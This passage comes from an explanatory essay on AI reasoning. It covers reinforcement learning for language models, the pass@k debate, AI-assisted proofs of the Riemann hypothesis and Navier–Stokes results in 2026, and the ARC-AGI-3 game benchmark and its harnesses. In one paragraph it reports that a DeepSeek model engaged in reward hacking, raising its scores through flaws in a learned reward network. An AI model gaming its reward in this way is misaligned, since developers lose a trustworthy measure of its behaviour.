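DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.8% of those competition problems, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% and wrote only 711 tokens on average. The models also differ in training, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of time. Giving one model more time is a cleaner test. When GPT-4o answered each problem in a 2024 American mathematics exam 64 times and researchers scored its most common answer, its score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. The attempts were independent, so none could build on or correct another.

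The same procedure raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 79.8% to 86.7%. The model solved 90% of the problems in at least one of its 64 attempts, so even a perfect outside checker would have added only about three percentage points to the voting score, or one question on a 30-question exam. Kambhampati's outside checker may therefore matter less for a model that usually finds the right answer, although it would still be valuable where a single wrong plan would do serious harm.

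More thinking does not always help. *Embo-Harness* (2026) tested recent GPT models on controlling a robot and found that higher reasoning effort generally improved performance, but medium effort did better than high. More thinking can also be very expensive even when it helps, as it did for o3 on ARC-AGI puzzles. Some models may also reach their token limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning for the disguised planning tasks than for the plain ones, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

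### Why tree search failed for DeepSeek

DeepSeek also tried to improve its model with Monte Carlo tree search, following the example of AlphaGo and AlphaZero. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how the researchers divided answers into steps that a search program could explore, using a separate value model to estimate which partial answers were promising. They then trained both models on the answers the search found, and repeated the process.

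This worked poorly for two reasons. One was that the search had too many options. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, far more than the moves open to a Go player, and the number of possible answers multiplies with every token. The researchers limited how many continuations the search could try at each point. With that limit, it tended to get stuck on answers that were better than similar ones but not the best overall.

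The other reason was the value model, which had to judge whether an unfinished argument was going well. This is hard to judge, and bad judgements lead the search to explore the wrong continuations. DeepSeek therefore could not get search and training to improve each other, as they had in AlphaGo. It concluded that tree search might still help a trained model answer questions if a good value model was available.

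The board-game system by Schultz and colleagues avoided both problems, because chess has few legal moves and Stockfish could supply accurate values. DeepSeek's failure therefore shows how much tree search with a language model depends on a manageable list of options and a reliable way to judge unfinished work. It does not show that the two are incompatible. Gao's 2020 proposal also needed such a list and a way to judge unfinished work.

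Simpler attempts to impose a planning procedure have not done much better. Huang and colleagues had models keep files of situations to explore, situations already visited, dead ends and possible answers. This did not improve on an ordinary chain of thought for seven of the eight models. *Embo-Harness* reports that having a model divide a robot's task into subtasks beforehand took longer and did not improve results. This may be because current models already do some of this planning in their written reasoning, or even before they write anything.

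### Looking ahead inside the network

A chess network could find a good move without considering what happens next, for example by learning to recognise the pattern of a knight attacking two pieces. Jenner and colleagues therefore had to examine the activations of Leela Chess Zero's network to show that it looks ahead.

An outside search program still helped create this ability. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* explains that training taught Leela's network to match how often a tree search had visited each move. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found could therefore be a compressed version of that search. Their finding shows that a network can look ahead without a search program during play, but it doesn't show that a network could learn to do so from text alone.

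The evidence from poetry is more relevant to language models, because they learned to rhyme without a search program. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line that ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations already represented "rabbit", the word that would end the line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green", although this no longer rhymed. The representation of the final word therefore shaped the words before it, which Hanna and Ameisen require for planning.

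Planning one line of verse is a modest achievement, and Hanna and Ameisen found that smaller open models seldom managed it. Models may also fail to use what they represent. Huang and colleagues trained a probe to judge from a model's activations whether a proposed answer was valid. The probe was right 66% of the time, while the models' stated judgements were right only 50%. The probe had the advantage of training on labelled examples, but the result suggests that the models didn't use some of the useful information in their activations when they answered.

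Unlike written working, internal look-ahead is also limited by the network's number of layers. The version of Leela that Cruz studied has 15 layers, so it must finish looking ahead within 15 successive stages.

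## Has reinforcement learning taken language models beyond human reasoning?

Unlike text prediction, reinforcement learning can reward an answer that no person would have reached, so in principle it could take a language model beyond human reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether it does this or only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally.

### Learning from checkable rewards

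DeepSeek's training begins with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. For R1-Zero, the first version of its reasoning model, DeepSeek used no human examples of reasoning, because its researchers suspected that human habits would limit what the model could discover. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a cycle of four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, each with its own chain of thought.
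2. A program scores them. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code on a set of tests. The model also earns a reward for putting its working and its answer in the right places.
3. The program calculates each answer's advantage, A, which measures how far its reward r is above or below the group's average.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

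The formula for the advantage is:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5, and writes four answers. One answer, 47, is correct, and the other three, 33, 46 and 53, are wrong. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. If two of the four had been right, the advantages would have been 1 and −1, so a correct answer gets a larger advantage when fewer answers are correct. If all four had been right, or all wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

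The reward depends only on the final answer, so a chain of thought that reaches 47 through two mistakes that cancel out gets the same reward as a sound one. The full formula also limits how much one update can change an answer's probability, and penalises the model for differing too much from an earlier copy of itself.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 rounds, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in all. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, which is well above the average human competitor but does not show that it could beat the best. Its written reasoning grew longer during training, and it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step. The reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. When DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, performance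 fell slightly.

### Searching for proofs

DeepSeek's method needs questions with known answers or ready-made tests, which open research problems don't have. But a program can check a proof of something nobody has proved before if it is written in a formal language such as Lean. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for Lean proofs much as AlphaZero searches for chess moves.

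The "position" is the list of statements that remain to be proved, and a "move" is a line of proof. For example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even might start by writing the numbers as 2a and 2b. Lean then displays what remains to be proved, which is that 2a + 2b is even. A second move rewrites this sum as 2(a + b), which completes the proof. Lean rejects any line that does not follow, just as the rules of chess exclude illegal moves. AlphaProof's network suggests promising lines, and a tree search explores them.

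To provide enough practice, the developers used software to translate problems into Lean, producing 80 million statements, according to Nature Asia (2025). The translations did not all have to be faithful, because Lean can also check proofs of mistranslated problems, which makes them usable for practice.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof and a separate geometry system solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. Contestants have nine hours, but the systems needed several days of computation, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025).

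AlphaProof could use Lean to check whether each step was valid, though not whether it was useful. DeepSeek had no such check when its own attempt at tree search failed. But AlphaProof works only on problems that a person or program has translated into Lean, and it cannot discuss everyday subjects. The systems behind the mathematical results of 2026 are closer to a single system that combines human-like concepts with superhuman planning, because they are language models that can write both ordinary mathematics and Lean.

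### New ability, or greater reliability?

If reinforcement learning only raises the odds of answers that the base model already gives now and then, the base model should be able to match the trained one when it has enough tries. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each independent try,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

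A model with a 1% chance per try has a pass@256 of 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 tries. In the researchers' own training runs, the success rate on the training questions with one try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of questions solved at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) fell.

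Training can raise a model's average score on a single try while reducing the number of problems it solves when given many tries. Suppose that before training a model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems on a single try, and that afterwards it solves 50 of them 90% of the time and never solves the rest. Its average on a single try has risen from 1% to 45%, but with 256 tries at each problem it now solves 50 problems instead of about 92.

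DeepSeek's formula suggests why this might happen. A question that the model answers correctly 1% of the time produces at least one correct answer in only about 15% of groups of 16. In the other 85%, all the answers are wrong, so the model can learn only from the reward for layout. Training on easier questions also strengthens the approaches that work on those, and may make the model less likely to use a rarer approach that the hard question needs.

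Lucky guesses do not explain the finding. Answers in the American exam are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working for the hardest problems. On that exam, the base model produced at least one sound chain of thought on five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model on four of six. The results were also similar in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

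Distillation, which trains one model on another's reasoning, had a different effect. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought solved more problems than its base model at every number of tries. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can bring in new ways of reasoning while current reinforcement learning does not. But R1's own reasoning came partly from reinforcement learning, which leaves open whether that training gave R1 new ways of reasoning in the first place.

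Yue and colleagues had left open whether much longer training would change their result. Other researchers replied that the training had been too short or poorly organised. Liu, Diao and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia (2025), in *ProRL*, reported that a small model trained for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks solved some problems that its base model failed however often it tried. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for a curriculum, which means choosing problems to suit the model's current ability. The reasoning follows from the formula. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, only about one in 625 groups of 16 answers will contain a correct one. If practice on easier problems first raises the rate to 1%, roughly one group in seven will.

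Pass@k also becomes less informative as problems get longer. Suppose a proof needs ten steps, and a base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in ten billion tries. If training raises the rate to 90% per step, the model will succeed about 35% of the time. The base model could already produce every step, but in practice no one could have obtained the whole proof from it. Yue and colleagues acknowledge a version of this point, noting that even random text would eventually contain a correct solution. For long problems, then, making each step more reliable can amount to a new ability.

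Their finding still looks sound for the models and training they studied, which resemble what was common in early 2025. It doesn't settle what happened in the systems that produced the mathematical results of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have not released those systems, so nobody outside the companies can compare them with their base models.

### From known answers to open problems

When a program can check the answers, pass@k measures what a system can achieve in practice. A model that proves a theorem once in 256 tries has still proved it, because a proof checker will discard the 255 failures. The stranded wedding guest has no such checker and can follow only one plan. Mathematics therefore suits these systems, and their most impressive results have come from it.

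In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but this early claim was wrong. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the website listing these problems marks one as "open" when Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers that Bloom had missed, which was useful, but it hadn't discovered new ones.

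Progress after that was fast. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems with known answers, maintained by the research group Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had found errors in 42% of the problems across all FrontierMath tiers, but the corrections cannot account for most of the rise. The test shows that models can match experts on hard problems, but it cannot show that they surpass them, because the experts who wrote the problems already knew the answers.

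The next results concerned unsolved problems. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had been unable to settle the Riemann hypothesis but had found a new partial result in the attempt. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that, apart from some simple exceptions, the Riemann zeta function equals zero only at inputs whose real part is 1/2. If it is true, the count of prime numbers stays as close as possible to the formula that estimates it.

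On September 8, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. It shows that a smooth fluid driven by a smooth force can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that an unreleased model worked on the problem for about 88 hours, with up to 10,000 copies running at once and exchanging 2.7 million messages. The work used about 130 billion tokens and cost millions of dollars. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

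On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published what it judged significant. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. One manuscript claimed that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that people had edited this manuscript for readability and that it was among the few that did not follow OpenAI's standard procedure.

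On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with an internal version of Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, with a four-page note in English.

### What outsiders have checked

A valid Lean proof can still prove the wrong thing if its formal statement differs from the intended problem. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) rules this out for Alpöge's proof. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement. Dozens of people compiled the code successfully, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have themselves been proved unable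 to accept a false proof.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also confirmed that the proof adds no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that he checked an extension of the hypothesis to a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

The other results have had less scrutiny. By December 2026 they stood as follows:

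| Result | What others had checked |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | Outside experts confirmed both the statement and the proof |
| Extension to Dirichlet L-functions (Alpöge and Claude) | Sutherland's checks passed |
| Navier–Stokes with a driving force (OpenAI) | OpenAI published a Lean proof, and outside mathematicians believe the result is correct |
| Navier–Stokes without a force (Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with AI) | No outside check by late November |
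| No zeros above 7/8 (OpenAI) | Human experts worked through the argument |
| The other October manuscripts (OpenAI) | Mostly awaiting independent review |

Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had "unpacked" the 7/8 result by mid-October. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in the rest of the October release had Lean versions. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

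The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars each for the Riemann and Navier–Stokes problems, had not decided whether to pay for the Riemann proof. Its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

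### Speed, breadth and depth

A system could be superhuman at mathematics by working faster than people, by covering more subjects than any one person, or by finding arguments that the best mathematicians could not. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

The evidence for speed is strong, although much of that speed comes from running many copies at once. Ten thousand copies running for 88 hours would do about 100 years of continuous work, and a person reading 130 billion tokens at 250 words a minute would need more than 600 years. OpenAI's model also started on the problem when people were already close to solving it. Buckmaster, of New York University, and Alpöge had spent nearly a year on related problems, using both Claude and an OpenAI programming tool. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before it became public, but that it cannot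 rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. It is therefore hard to say how much of the approach the model found by itself.

The October manuscripts are the best evidence of breadth. They cover number theory, geometry, algebra and mathematical physics, and no mathematician does research across all of these. The range would probably still be beyond any one person's even if many of the unchecked proofs turned out to be wrong. But the success rate was modest. The published groups of results number less than a tenth of the problems OpenAI posed, though some of the other problems may have had solutions that OpenAI thought too minor to publish. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland advised treating that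 claim as unverified until others can use the model.

Depth is harder to judge, and the Riemann proof is the main case. Alpöge says that he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. He admits in his note that he is not yet an expert in those parts and that his summary of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. The Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. The Lean checks don't show how much credit each deserves, because they test only the proof.

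The Riemann hypothesis was one of the six problems that OpenAI gave its model in September, and the model did not solve it. This is only weak evidence that Claude needed human direction, because the attempt used a different model and lasted only days. On the day that Alpöge announced his proof, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released a draft proof that he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. Brian Conrad of Stanford, who once supervised Masullo's doctorate, called it credible and without major gaps, according to a news report reposted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Mathematicians are still checking the draft. If it holds up, at least one person was able to prove the theorem without AI, which would suggest that Claude's advantage was more in speed than in depth of reasoning.

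Even so, Claude produced parts of a correct proof that its expert collaborator could not yet explain, on a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years. That goes well beyond making familiar human reasoning more reliable. It shows that a person and a model together reasoned at a superhuman level, and it makes it quite likely that the model itself did so on some of the steps. How much reinforcement learning contributed is unknown, because nobody outside Anthropic can test the model with and without it.

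### Research without an answer key

Proof checkers can test whether an argument is valid but not whether anyone can learn from it, and the models have done noticeably worse at the second. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript runs to 166 dense pages. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his own work, says the manuscript "is not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting before it could help the field. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a colleague of its writer found an October paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

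Developers can reward qualities such as clarity, but scoring them is less reliable. For ordinary conversation, DeepSeek trained a second network on 66,000 pairs of replies to predict which one was more helpful, and used its predictions as a reward. The longer such training continued, the more the model tended to raise its scores through flaws in the second network's scoring rather than through better replies, a problem known as reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used this reward in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage, and did not use trained networks to score reasoning tasks.

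Scientific research combines work that a program can check, such as whether code runs, with decisions that it can't, such as which experiment would answer the question and what the results mean. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended in much the same way. Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges already had their own answers, which may have made them harder to satisfy. But the split is what one would expect if training with checkable rewards mainly improves work that a program can check.

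A more ambitious claim comes from biology, where Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, some of the apparent discovery may have come from what people had told the model. A proof checker could not resolve a dispute like this, because the enzymes may work as Anthropic describes regardless of who first understood them. Measuring Claude's contribution would require knowing what it had been told before it began.

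## Learning unfamiliar games

Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark it built, in March 2026. It tests what a model can work out for itself by giving it new games without explaining the rules. The model has to discover how the objects in a game behave, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. The benchmark therefore requires a model to form concepts and then plan with them.

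MuZero also learned games without knowing the rules, but only through an enormous amount of play. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, the first level takes fewer than five actions and the sixth takes about 50, so a system that learns only by trial and error has almost no time to learn.

### The games

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes 135 games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo the last move. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reactions don't help.

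The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, because a picture of a key, for example, would suggest what the object was for. Players can rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist and collide, things fall, one shape can be inside another, and some objects pursue goals. Lake and colleagues had listed several of these among the ideas people bring to a new game.

The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. To check that two games were distinct, the designers tested whether one program could solve both in less than half the combined length of two separate solutions. They also generally rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

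The instructions to a model begin, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The model also learns which actions are available, but it has to work out what counts as winning from what happens in the game.

ARC Prize tested the games on more than 450 members of the public in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, once each, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games refers to this threshold, and does not mean that most people can solve any given game. According to figures in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, players succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games. All ten players finished one of these games, while only two of 14 finished another.

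### How the score works

The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number a person takes. For each level that the model completes,

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

where a is the model's number of actions and h is the human baseline. If people need 10 actions and the model takes 20, it scores 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. In official tests, however, ARC Prize stops a model once it has taken five times as many actions as people do, so in practice a completed level scores at least 4%. Thinking is free, because only actions that affect the game count.

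At first, the baseline h came from the second-best of ten first-time players, and no level could score more than 1. ARC Prize changed both rules in April 2026 after finding a problem with each. A lucky choice early in a level could produce a baseline that other players had no fair chance of matching. And because of the cap, someone who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still could not get 100%. The baseline now comes from the median player among those who completed the level, or the slower of the middle two if an even number of players completed it.

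Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the sixth level has six times the weight of the first, and a model that completes only the first five cannot score above 15/21, or about 71%. The final score is the average over all games.

Squaring makes low scores hard to interpret. A model can score 25% either by completing every level with twice as many actions as the median player, or by matching the median player in a quarter of the games and completing no levels in the rest. Squaring also magnifies improvements, because halving the number of actions quadruples the score.

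The scale also stops at 100%, so it cannot measure superhuman play. A pseudonymous forum critic, momom2, made this complaint and also objected that the baseline leaves out everyone who failed. Both points are fair. A model that matches the median successful player does better than the typical person who tried, but it may still be much worse than the best players.

### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

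ARC Prize bases its official scores on 55 games that it does not publish. The leading models did very badly at first and then improved quickly:

| Month in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |
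| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% |

If every game had six levels, a score of 0.5% would be equivalent to completing the first level of about six games at the median player's pace and nothing else. The October and November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not list the harness used for each one. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, close to Astra's score with OpenAI's memory features, so the later scores may also depend on such features.

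The models' written reasoning suggests they improved partly by forming better concepts of each game. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 treated what it saw as objects and systems, whereas Opus 4.7 had treated it as pictures. Opus 5 wrote equations for reflections. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra wrote the rules of a game as logical statements and invented a shorthand for tracking the position and planning its moves.

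Like EMPA, the program by Tsividis and colleagues, Astra planned with explicit rules. But Astra had to find the objects in a grid of coloured cells and devise its own notation, whereas EMPA's designers had supplied both.

Good scores on ARC Prize's older puzzles do not guarantee good scores on the games. On ARC-AGI-2, which provides the examples needed to find each rule, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7%. On the games, Sonnet scored 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%. Different harnesses may account for some of this gap, but it still suggests that finding a rule in given examples is quite different from deciding which actions would reveal the rule and then using it.

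### What a model remembers between moves

In July 2026, the official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A person playing a new game remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, but Sol could see only its past moves and some brief notes, not the plans behind those moves.

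The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record would hold only about 40 grids. On a long level, Sol could lose the record of its first experiments before finishing the level.

OpenAI ran the public games again, this time keeping Sol's earlier reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it (a feature called compaction). Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens because it no longer had to work out the game from scratch before each move. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the same games.

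These results do not show that Sol was better than Opus 5. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score comes from the public games, which are easier than the unpublished ones.

Chollet replied to OpenAI that he objects to a harness built for ARC-AGI-3 or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use and that nobody developed for the test, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that comparing companies becomes harder when each has different settings.

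ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways. Its standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it has chosen to keep. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, uses the developer's own methods for preserving reasoning and summarising long records. Astra's score depended far more on the harness than on how much it reasoned:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
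| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also reports that Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none". That setting should leave little private reasoning to preserve. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from a better record of the game itself.

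The Next Web rightly objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Sol had the standard harness. With the same harness, Astra scored 62.7%. But The Next Web's headline goes too far in crediting the 99.9% to the harness rather than the model. The adapter gives Astra something closer to the memory that human players had all along, but does not tell it a game's rules, its goal or a strategy for winning. The higher score therefore seems more informative about what one trained system can do, while the standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies.

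### Aids that someone built for the games

A harness that supplies a strategy can greatly raise a model's score on one game but not help on another. ARC Prize invited researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested them on the other public games. On a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a harness from Duke University that let it run programs to search its own past moves, and zero without that harness. On another game, it scored zero with or without the harness.

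The harness apparently carried over to one new game but not to another, since neither was among the three its builders had started from. The example therefore doesn't quite support the conclusion in *ARC-AGI-3* that such aids work only on games their builders have seen. The failure on the second game was still striking, because at least ten of the 14 people who tried it completed six or more of its nine levels.

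The Next Web also reports that Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to completing every level when it used a harness from Nvidia. The more closely Nvidia designed the harness around these games, the less of this result can be credited to the model.

### Practice on similar puzzles

Keeping the games secret does not stop developers from training models on games like them. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could work for the older ARC puzzles. A developer asks a model to invent new puzzles and solve them, uses a program to check the answers, and trains the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of puzzles, the model may have practised something similar to every puzzle in the secret set.

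ARC Prize believes something like this happened with the older tests, whether or not developers intended it. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly wrote that the number 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta. The prompt had mentioned neither the test nor the colours, so the model must have seen many such puzzles in training. ARC Prize tried to prevent this in ARC-AGI-3 by making the secret games harder than the public ones and giving them mostly different rules.

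Opus 5 was the first model to raise serious doubts about whether that had worked. It scored about 20 times as high as Opus 4.8, and Anthropic had developed it after the format became public. As The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out, Anthropic could have trained it on similar games without having seen the secret ones, but nobody has shown that it did.

Guanghan Ning looked into this using Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games that he maintains. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Claude Fable 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common rules, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning said he would expect these results if Anthropic had trained the model on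 games of the same general type.

Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, thought the results did not rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. A poor result on one game might be due to chance, and Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, though much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

The sizes of the gains are also hard to compare unless the two tests use similar scales. ARC-AGI-3 squares the result, so a model that went from taking four times as many actions as people to taking twice as many would rise from about 6% to 25%. The same progress might look modest on a scale without squaring. Stronger evidence of practice is that Opus 5 stated the rules of one puzzle before making a move. It had not seen the rules in action, so it must have recognised the type of game and guessed the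 rest, much as an experienced player would.

Skill gained through this kind of practice still has some value, since people also get better at new games by playing many others. But the practice limits what the score can show about situations unlike any the model has trained on. The evidence for general skill would be stronger if the models that score nearly 100% on ARC-AGI-3 also did well on private games with a different format.

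### What a perfect score establishes

On the day OpenAI launched Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on the model as the arrival of AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes ARC Prize's Kamradt as writing that Astra represents meaningful progress, but "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize had said when it released the test that a top score would not prove that a system was AGI, because closed puzzles in which the same action always has the same effect leave out much of what makes the real world difficult.

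*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Astra, run with the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Astra was therefore clearly better than the typical successful tester at saving actions. But this does not show that Astra is superhuman at learning new games, because the testers were members of the public, about ten per game, whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill. Showing that would require a comparison with people who are exceptionally good at puzzle games.

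Astra used actions efficiently, but it was expensive to run. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers less than $20 for each game they completed.

The games also do not require the kind of planning MuZero is known for. Half of all human attempts lasted less than about seven and a half minutes. The main difficulty is working out the rules, and once a player knows them, many levels probably need little search. A model could score 100% and still be weak at puzzles that need a lot of search, such as Sokoban.

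Within those limits, the results answer one of the main objections to language models. Chollet had argued that skill at a fixed task shows only how much practice the developer gave the system. Astra learned games it had not seen before in fewer actions than most successful human players, without an outside search program and without being told the rules. MuZero could not have done this, and the language models of March 2026 could make hardly any progress. Practice on similar games may have helped Astra, but it would still have had to work out each game's details as it played.

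Because ARC-AGI-3 avoids language, it does not test whether a model can plan from a description. A closer test of the strong reading would describe an unfamiliar game in ordinary words, leave some details to common sense, and compare the model's first attempt with those of the best human players.

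## Do concepts stay human-like when performance becomes superhuman?

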